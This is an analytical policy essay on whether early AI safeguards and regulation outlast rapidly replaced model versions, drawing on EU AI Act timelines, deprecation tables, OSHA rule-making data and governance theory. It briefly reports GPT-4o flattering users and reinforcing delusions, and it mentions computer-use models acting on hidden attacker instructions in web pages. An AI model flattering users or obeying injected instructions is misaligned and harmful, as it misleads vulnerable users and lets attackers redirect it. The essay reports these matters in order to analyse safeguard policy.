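# Planning Safe AI Deployment Before the Capabilities Arrive: Do Early Safeguards Last Through Later Versions?

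## The argument and what it assumes

AI companies release a model, then replace it some months later with a better one. Each model released this way is called a version. Legislatures, standards bodies and large organisations move far more slowly, and people who work on AI policy disagree about what follows from this difference in speed. One view is that people should work out the safety practices for a capability, and the plans for putting it to good use, before any model has it.

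The European Union's AI Act shows how much faster AI can develop than the law. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Tekla Emborg wrote in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) that the proposal dealt only with AI systems for specific purposes and did not anticipate language models like GPT-4, so legislators were still fighting over such models in the last weeks of negotiation. The final rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

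OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4 before the European deadline for compliance. Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reported OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, three months before the rules began. Developers kept their access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of withdrawals, gives closing dates of 26 March 2026 for the March 2023 release and 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 release, the latter more than nine months before the deadline.

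The rules did apply to GPT-5 without a grace period, because OpenAI dated its first GPT-5 release 7 August 2025, five days after they took effect. GPT-5 is also listed for withdrawal, on 11 December 2026. Legislators had argued over GPT-4 and ended up regulating its successor. That doesn't settle whether the rules suit GPT-5, and some parts of the Act look better suited than others. The European Commission explains that the category of models "with systemic risk" is meant to capture the most advanced models of the moment, and that its membership may change over time. That aim can outlast any particular model. The Act also identifies these models by a training threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), which reflects what the largest models needed at one point in time.

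### Five premises and two conclusions

Written out in full, the argument for early preparation has five premises.

1. Better versions supersede AI models within months.
2. Laws, standards and organisations take years to respond to a new capability.
3. A response that people design for today's version will therefore meet a different one.
4. Safeguards that people build early persist into later versions.
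5. Building them early teaches skills that nobody can acquire later in a hurry.

A newer model can supersede an older one at the top of the rankings, in a product or in actual use, and these can happen on different dates. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, but OpenAI kept it available to developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The years in premise 2 are institutional lag, the time between a capability appearing and a working response from laws, standards bodies or organisations. A safeguard is anything people use to prevent or limit harm, including a filter inside a product, a test before release, a company policy, a technical standard or a statute.

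Persistence is the degree to which a safeguard built for one version stays in place and still works in later versions. A company may drop a filter when it rebuilds its product, or keep the filter while users of the new model find easy ways around it. Similarly, the European training threshold could stay in force but stop working as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation.

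Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. If next year's model differs so much from this year's that a rule written now will misfire, a safeguard built now should misfire too. The argument works only if some safeguards depend on things that change less than the models do. A duty to test every new model before release might be one such safeguard. The specific test questions probably are not, since a better model may answer all of them, and the examiners would then learn nothing. So premise 4 cannot hold for safeguards in general, and anyone who relies on it has to say which kind of safeguard they mean.

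People also use the argument to support two conclusions, which they tend to conflate. The first is that they should prepare safeguards early. The second is that they should prepare early to roll out beneficial uses quickly, so that, for example, software owners have the staff, budget and legal permission to start repairing security holes as soon as a model can find them.

Early safeguards and early rollout plans need different support. A rollout plan has to be ready for one version rather than last through several, but someone has to predict correctly which capability is coming. It is urgent because of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing in leading models and becoming widely available, including to attackers. An official who thinks every AI safeguard is out of date within a year can still want the repair teams in place, and proof that safeguards last for decades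 would not help that official decide whether to hire them. The risks of acting too early also differ. A premature safeguard may give false assurance, while a premature rollout plan ties up money or, worse, puts into use a system that is not fit for the job.

### The same premise, used for waiting

The short life of each version supports the opposite advice equally well. If today's models will be gone in a year or two, rules designed for them will soon have nothing to apply to, and regulators would do better to save their effort for versions that last.

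In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan explains why regulators find waiting attractive. Early rules can stifle a technology that is still taking shape. Evidence about its risks appears only once many people use it, and some technologies fail before then, which wastes the work of regulating them. Early rules may also be too strict or too lax, because nobody yet knows what they should require. These reasons are sensible, and waiting has worked well enough with slower technologies.

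They assume that the technology will settle down. Margan doubts that AI will, because he says it changes so quickly that draft regulations can become irrelevant before they take effect. A regulator who waits for the technology to mature may therefore wait indefinitely. But rapid change is also a problem for a regulator who acts early, whose rules have to keep up with it for longer. Rapid change alone is therefore no reason to prefer either approach.

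The choice between them depends on premise 4. Suppose that with each new version, a fixed share of the earlier safety work stays in place and keeps working. After five replacements, 59 per cent of the original work survives if that share is nine-tenths, but only about 3 per cent if it is one half. In the first case, a team that starts now has a large head start over a team that waits. In the second, the two teams have almost the same safeguards by the fifth replacement, and the early team's only lasting advantage is what it learned (premise 5). Real safeguards do not wear away this evenly (a statute might hold for ten versions and fail at the eleventh), but the gap between these results gives a rough idea of how much the advantage of starting early depends on whether safeguards last.

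A safeguard that protects only the users of the current version may still be worth building for their sake. But that benefit is a poor reason to build it before the capability exists.

### Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the idea that institutions trail behind technology. He distinguished material culture, such as factories, machines and houses, from the "adaptive" culture of customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. He held that material conditions usually change first and that the adaptive culture catches up after a delay that can last many years.

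Ogburn's main test was the treatment of injured workers in the United States. Under the common law, a worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker was to blame. That had been tolerable when tools were simple and accidents few. Ogburn judged that railways and machine industry had made automatic compensation necessary sometime between 1850 and 1870, but American states did not adopt it in large numbers until around 1915, a lag of about half a century. Germany had such a system in the 1880s, so the idea was available to Americans decades before most of that adoption.

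The end of that half-century is the recorded date when a state passed its law, but the start is a judgement about when it should have done so. Ogburn had to make that judgement partly by applying an accident rate from 1913 to the workforce of 1870. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics attacked his concept for this subjectivity. It attributes the concept's long survival to the way it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Complaints that AI law is "late" deserve the same suspicion until the people making them say when it was due.

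Ogburn allowed that people could in principle work out an adaptation before the material change arrived, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. The case for preparing AI safeguards early assumes that people can do this for AI.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why the bet is hard. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage, which later writers call the Collingridge dilemma, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They complain that many who cite it engage little with the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open so that nobody has to rely on a single one.

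*Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control, and points out that it assumes a technology normally starts out fluid before companies deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A series of AI versions does not follow that order neatly. Each model is new at release, while customers' software, staff habits and the interfaces that connect them keep getting older and harder to change. Experience with one version can warn people about the next if the two are enough alike, which eases the knowledge side of the dilemma. It does not make control easier, because the systems and habits around a new model are already hard to change when it arrives.

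Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the best-known version of the complaint about speed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he defined the pacing problem as the case where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had argued this more fully in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), where he complained that law assumes a static world and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. His example of the first problem is American air-quality law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the ozone limit of the day, but the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit regularly. Once the agency changed the limit, the duties no longer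 made sense.

In his introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland argues for starting early. He observes that "regulations often address a snapshot of a technology", but gives two reasons why lawyers should follow a technology from its beginnings. The first is that they will find it easier to learn as it develops than all at once, which is close to premise 5. The second is lock-in, in which other systems come to depend on an early design until switching costs too much, even when a better choice exists.

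Yet Marchant's own remedies offer little support for the hope that early rules will last. He recommends faster rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews, broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. He had seen old rules stay in force long after they stopped making sense, and he wanted them gone. On his account, the first three premises are true, and premise 4 is true of many laws, but this is a problem because those laws remain in place when they no longer work.

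Others accept that technology outruns the law but oppose any early action. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer discussed the bioethicist Wendell Wallach's call for "upstream" governance, meaning control before a technology becomes entrenched. Thierer saw this call as restating Collingridge's dilemma. He objected to such proposals much as he objected to the precautionary principle, the rule that developers must prove an innovation harmless before it can go ahead.

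### Releasing safety practices before they are ready

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a way to start early that does not require the first attempt to last. Nuclear power regulators can quantify the ways a reactor core might be damaged. He argues that AI risk management could take decades to become that mature, partly because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so nobody can study them. He describes two camps that would still wait for this maturity, one by delaying AI development and the other by delaying regulation.

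Karnofsky wants companies to develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He applies this to if-then commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. He expects early commitments to be vague and poorly justified, and he would rather critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it listed as open.

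This makes the argument depend more on premise 5 than on premise 4. The approach could work even if the first safeguards don't last, as long as the people who built them learn something. By Karnofsky's own account, companies had published few updates to their commitments as of December 2024, so the revisions that the plan relies on were still mostly hoped for at that point.

He also doubts that governments can work this way. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but every amendment to a law means another political battle, perhaps between coalitions whose relative strength has changed. An agency is also hard to disempower once it exists. He suggests lighter measures. A law could require companies to publish risk practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to them. Government institutes could have expert staff but little enforcement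 power. Legislators could also shape which lawsuits people can bring over AI harms, while courts judge the individual cases.

The first of these would let AI companies write much of the substance of their own safeguards, and Karnofsky discloses that his marriage to the president of Anthropic gives him financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can check his point about the difficulty of amending laws against a legislature's record, so the disclosure matters more for his claim that the realistic alternative to loose company commitments is probably no risk management at all until the science is clearer. He gives little evidence for that forecast.

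## How quickly AI models are replaced

Every side of this dispute accepts premise 1, that better versions supersede AI models within months. The premise is truer in some senses than in others, because a model can lose first place years before its maker withdraws it or its users stop using it.

### Losing first place

The research group Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. One benchmark can't track progress for long, because the best models soon answer nearly every question on it. To compare models released years apart, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, linking results on that test to overall capability. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

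Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year, far longer than any model since. Epoch AI's underlying analysis puts the lead at 352 days, ending when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Most new leaders were only slightly better than the model they overtook. The top score rose by about 35 points over seventeen changes of leader, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in June 2026. The average gain of roughly two points is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. GPT-5 led for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro, a variant from the same company, overtook it by less than half a point. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads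 would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Small improvements add up when releases are this frequent. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The date of the change is uncertain (the 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024), and Epoch did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit equally well. The acceleration itself looks fairly solid, because even the low estimate for the later period, 13 points a year, is above the high estimate for the earlier one, 11.

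METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's figures, as listed by Epoch AI, rise from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling every five or six months. The interval for the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate runs from under two hours to more than twenty, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about four months to more than seven.

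Releases came just as quickly in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks later on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays in support. Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available between 13 October and 18 November. Anthropic's schedule sets each model's earliest retirement date a year after its release, and those dates imply twelve separate release days in 2026 up to 9 November.

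As a claim about first place, then, premise 1 is true and even cautious, since the usual lead lasts weeks.

### Withdrawal by the maker

A model usually stays on sale after it loses first place. Developers use models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the maker's computers. Makers publish the dates after which requests to a model will stop working. The main sources for these dates are Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation pages and Google's changelog. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, covers the most recent changes. The table below combines these withdrawal dates with release dates from Epoch and Google. Notice is the time between the announcement of a withdrawal and the withdrawal itself.

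| Model | Released | Withdrawn or due to be | Time in service | Notice | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 189 days | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months | 114 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 months | 62 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Anthropic |
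| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 months | 184 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 26 months | 92 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 4.5 months | 91 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 183 days | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 103 days | Google |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Releasebot |
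| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 4 months | 11 days | Google |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 days | none listed | Google |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 63 days | 14 days | Releasebot |

Most models that left preview lasted between one and two years. Anthropic has withdrawn thirteen models from Claude 2 onwards, and their median time in service was about 16 months. Those released in 2025 lasted 12 to 14 months, but that range excludes 2025 models still in service, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's earlier practice was similar. Google Cloud lists two releases of Gemini 1.5 Pro that each ended exactly a year after launch.

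Google's newest models break this pattern. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026, and seven weeks later it announced that requests for Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon instead. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted an even shorter time.

Customers are also getting less warning. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every withdrawal announced since December 2025. Its guaranteed minimum is 60. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated two of them, effective 1 December. Shorter notice gives customers less time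 to repeat their safety checks on the replacement model.

Customers lose some of their work when a model is retired. They can fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, but OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the model they are based on. A hospital that had trained GPT-4o to refuse certain requests would have to find another way to get the same behaviour from its successor. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to close on 30 November 2026 and pointed them to another tool.

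Companies withdraw models in different ways. Requests to Anthropic's retired models return an error, so the customer finds out at once. Google increasingly redirects requests to a newer model, so the customer's software may keep running on a different model. Access does not always end on the date the developer lists. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

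The recommended replacements give some idea of how much cheaper a given level of capability has become. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. Google similarly recommends replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model from its smaller Flash line. A capability that once needed a company's best model can therefore remain available in a small model long after the first one is withdrawn, so safeguards against its misuse are still needed.

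Developers generally withdraw AI models a year or two after release, so "within months" is accurate only for preview models and Google's latest releases.

### Falling out of use

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) measured how long scientists keep using a model. She followed 62 large language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and used another model to separate papers that had used one in their research from those that only mentioned it. Use rose after release, peaked and then declined. The peak came after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. She defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23 per cent shorter with each later release year.

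The real decline may be less steep. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, and her data stop at the end of 2025, so her lifespan estimates could include a model from 2023 only if its use had peaked quickly. She reports that the result holds when she includes only models above a minimum age, which helps but can't account for peaks that haven't happened yet. Papers also appear months after the work they describe.

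Even so, 18 months is much longer than a seven-week lead. At the median rate, about eleven newer models could have held first place by the time scientists' use of a typical 2023 model peaked. Safeguards built only for the current leader will miss much of what people are using.

Ordinary users can also be slow to give up older models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after paying subscribers complained. Some wanted more time to move their creative work, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced its final removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Developers could keep using it through the API.

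GPT-4o's critics saw this attachment as part of the problem. VentureBeat reported one argument that the model tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of that harm. If that is right, the users who most needed protection from GPT-4o were the least willing to give it up, and a safeguard that existed only in GPT-5 would not have reached them.

Businesses may keep using an old model because a developer can "pin" a version, writing its exact name into the software so that the model's behaviour doesn't change without warning. The software then uses that version until someone edits the name or the maker switches the model off. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of Make, a service for automating office tasks, that any automation still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.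 A developer called Rinkesh described what happens to a company that misses such a change in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*. When Google added Gemini 4 Neon to CodeMender, its own tool for finding and fixing security flaws, it kept the older Gemini 3.8 Flash as the default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Makers can eventually force these customers to move, but they can't do so with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, works as well today as it did then and keeps any flaw Meta has since learned to avoid. Nobody can count such copies reliably, because they send no usage data back to the maker. Trišović found that release year predicted a model's scientific lifespan better than openness did, so most researchers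 probably drop old open models much as they drop closed ones. But a person who wants to use a model for harm needs only one copy. Since January 2026, the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Premise 1 is weakest on the speed of replacement. Popular use does shift to newer models, apparently faster than it used to, but the shift takes years more often than months, and some old versions never disappear.

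### When a new model changes what needs safeguarding

The leading model changed seventeen times after GPT-4, but not every change created a new safety problem. When Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, its time horizon was about 6 minutes, compared with GPT-4's 5. A company that had decided how closely to supervise GPT-4 on long tasks had little reason to revisit that decision, although it would still have had to test whether the new model refused dangerous requests as reliably. GPT-5's time horizon was more than two hours. Precautions that suit someone who checks an AI agent's work every few minutes may be useless to someone who sees only the result of an afternoon's work.

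The important changes are new capabilities and new kinds of access, and a ranking can miss both. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. A two-point gain on a general index could reflect a change that large, or only better answers to exam questions.

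A version can also become riskier without being replaced. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025. On 29 January 2026, it added support for its Computer Use tool, which lets a model operate software through the screen. The model kept its name, but it could now act on web pages that might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When Google brought the tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash that June, it included a detector for such instructions. A company that reviewed its safeguards only when a new version came out would have missed the January change.

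## How long laws, standards and organisations take to respond

Premise 2 is that laws, standards and organisations take years to respond to a new capability. A complete response has five stages: people notice what the capability does, officials agree that it needs a rule, they draft the rule, it takes effect, and regulators and companies build the staff, money and technical guidance to apply it. Organisations that want to use AI go through similar stages, with budgets and contracts in place of laws.

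People can spot a risk from AI quickly if they are looking for it. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this response. Harms that appear only in everyday use take longer to see, which creates what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed.

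Bengio and colleagues also write that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. This agrees with premise 2, but it is only a rough comparison, and there are firmer numbers for older kinds of regulation.

### Nearly eight years for a workplace safety standard

The best historical measure of how long standards take is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. It covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) to issue each one. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. OSHA needed an average of 39 months to turn a published proposal into a final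 rule, so more than half the time passed before it published a proposal.

OSHA staff spent much of that time gathering evidence. Courts require the agency to show that employers in each industry can comply technically and financially, so its staff visit worksites, for which they usually need the employer's permission. Designing a survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Priorities also shift because the agency's head typically serves about three years. Even so, Revae Moran of GAO could not fully explain why the scaffold standard took 19 years, which she said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* "doesn't necessarily make sense".

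OSHA's full response time was longer than these figures. The auditors started counting when OSHA publicly signalled that it was working on a standard, which leaves out the time before anyone acted on the hazard. They also averaged only finished standards, which excluded the one for silica dust. OSHA had been working on that standard since 1997 and still had no final rule in 2012.

But OSHA is slow even for a regulator. According to The Washington Times (2012), auditors found that it took about 50 per cent longer to issue rules than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. That implies roughly five years for the EPA and under four for the Transportation Department, which are probably better guides to ordinary rule-making than OSHA's eight.

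Deadlines helped OSHA finish sooner. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. But some of OSHA's fastest rules did not last. The 15-month rule set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, and an appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA finished an ergonomics rule a year after proposing it, by assigning nearly 50 staff instead of the usual five, but Congress then overturned it. OSHA also issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down all or part of five.

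Agencies spend much of the delay gathering evidence that will hold up in court, which makes it difficult to regulate AI capabilities in advance. Since a Supreme Court decision on benzene in 1980, OSHA has had to show that workers face a significant risk under present conditions before it can set a standard. No agency could meet that test for a capability that no model has yet. Early AI rules need a legal basis that demands less proof of harm, such as a statute that orders the agency to act.

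### The European AI Act

The AI Act has gone through all five stages, and its legislators have already had to amend it.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
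| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk duties enters into force | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products begin | 87 |

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, the same as OSHA's average from proposal to final rule. Legislators moved faster on general-purpose models, partly because they could add a chapter to a bill already under negotiation instead of starting a new law. The original proposal did not cover these models, but negotiators agreed on rules for them 13 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules took effect 19 months later.

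They settled on the training threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which of these models needed stricter duties. At the time, companies improved their models largely by training them with more computation. In September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which improved its answers by working through intermediate steps first. This technique, called inference-time scaling, uses more computation each time the model answers a question. Bengio and colleagues warn that it may make training thresholds less effective, because a company can make a model more capable without adding to the computation that regulators count. The threshold still covers the largest models, but it is more likely to miss a smaller model that matches them by using more computation per answer.

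The Act's duties on high-risk AI ran into a different problem, as the technical standards and national authorities they depended on were not ready in time. The standards were meant to spell out how a company could comply, and the authorities were meant to check that it had. The duties cover sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Those on sensitive uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing both delays. It postponed the duties on products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

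The Commission first suggested more flexible start dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a latest possible date for each group. Legislators instead adopted those latest dates as fixed ones. Companies can now plan for a definite date, but the duties will not begin before it even if the standards arrive early. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the official text appeared on 24 July 2026, so companies got this certainty only nine days before the original deadline.

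Most companies with high-risk systems will therefore have had 40 months from when the Act entered into force to comply with this part of it, slightly longer than legislators took to pass it. The work that legislators left to standards bodies and national governments caused a 16-month delay by itself.

The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to qualify for an exemption. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The rapid replacement of AI models might limit the damage if regulators decide that a new underlying model counts as a significant change, but a company that leaves an old system alone could keep the exemption for years.

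Legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Those duties, which negotiators added late, have applied since 2025, while the high-risk rules, which the Commission designed from the start, will not fully apply until 2028. One likely reason is that the rules for general-purpose models involve relatively few companies and a single supervisor, the Commission. The high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and standards for products as different as lifts and medical devices. The lag seems to depend more on how many organisations have to be ready before a rule can work than on how new the technology is.

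### Adoption inside the US government

Governments also respond to AI by using it, and a regulator that cannot use it may struggle to oversee companies that can. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies had adopted less AI than one would expect from the federal total. She blamed a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and poor incentives, since officials who try something new risk failure and gain little from success.

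Vaintrob expected the gap to widen, partly because an agency that stays a fixed number of years behind will fall further behind in capability if AI progress accelerates. On Epoch AI's index, a two-year delay amounted to about 17 points at the estimated rate of progress before April 2024, and about 31 points at the rate since.

A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the number of AI uses agencies reported rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, and the number of agencies reporting any rose from 21 to 41. These counts somewhat overstate the government's progress, because some of the growth probably came from clearer reporting instructions and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software. Five large agencies accounted for more than half the total. Of the uses whose stage was known, nearly 60 per cent were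 still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Brookings attributes part of the delay to budgeting, which starts a year and a half before the financial year begins. Agencies started planning around April 2025 for the year that began in October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after that planning started and will withdraw it ten weeks into the financial year. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new AI service may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months. Brookings warns that a pilot project may be obsolete before the agency can expand it.

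The safeguards lagged even further behind. Federal rules require agencies to describe their tests, impact assessments and monitoring for "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for an important decision. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation in 2025 lacked some of this information. This suggests that even a slow adopter can start using AI faster than it can show that the AI is safe, though some agencies may have run tests they didn't describe.

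### Whether slow adoption leaves more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that institutions must keep pace with model releases. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the pair's April 2025 essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a capability from making useful products and from diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt those products. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, one company invents a better language model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and then someone has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool.

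Several steps separate a new AI capability from its effects on society, and each limits how quickly those effects arrive. A model that passes the bar exam may still invent court cases, so a product needs reliability as well as ability. Users have to learn what the product is good for. Organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, as factories did when they switched to electricity, and sometimes laws have to change too. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. If he is right, model releases are a poor measure of how quickly AI is changing society, and legislators have time to see its effects before they write rules.

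Narayanan's main evidence is the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The federal pilots and the slow rise in scientists' use of new models that Trišović measured both fit this pattern. But the estimate of working hours is weak evidence about 2026, because it appeared in an essay published before most current AI agents existed.

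More recent figures support his view of how deeply people use AI, but count against his view of how widely they use it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and judge that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses it in some countries, though probably under 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A weekly user may do no more than ask for a recipe. Still, some harms need little use or few users, and can occur without employers reorganising their work. For example, tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness.

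Software security is a harder case for the argument. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a May 2025 essay of theirs with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". Disclosures of software vulnerabilities surged after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This was a sudden impact in one field, and it did not depend on wide adoption. However, their thesis is mostly about transformation of the economy, which the surge did not bring about.

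Narayanan and Kapoor have since addressed this kind of risk directly in a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The essay answers a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks the dangers in cybersecurity and biology justify restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient through ordinary policymaking, and they discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in this. Narayanan had said in his talk that the world was "on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks, with work still to do. If governments are reluctant to do that work, they may not use the time that slow diffusion gives them. Resilience also takes time to build, so Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policy is itself a form of early preparation.

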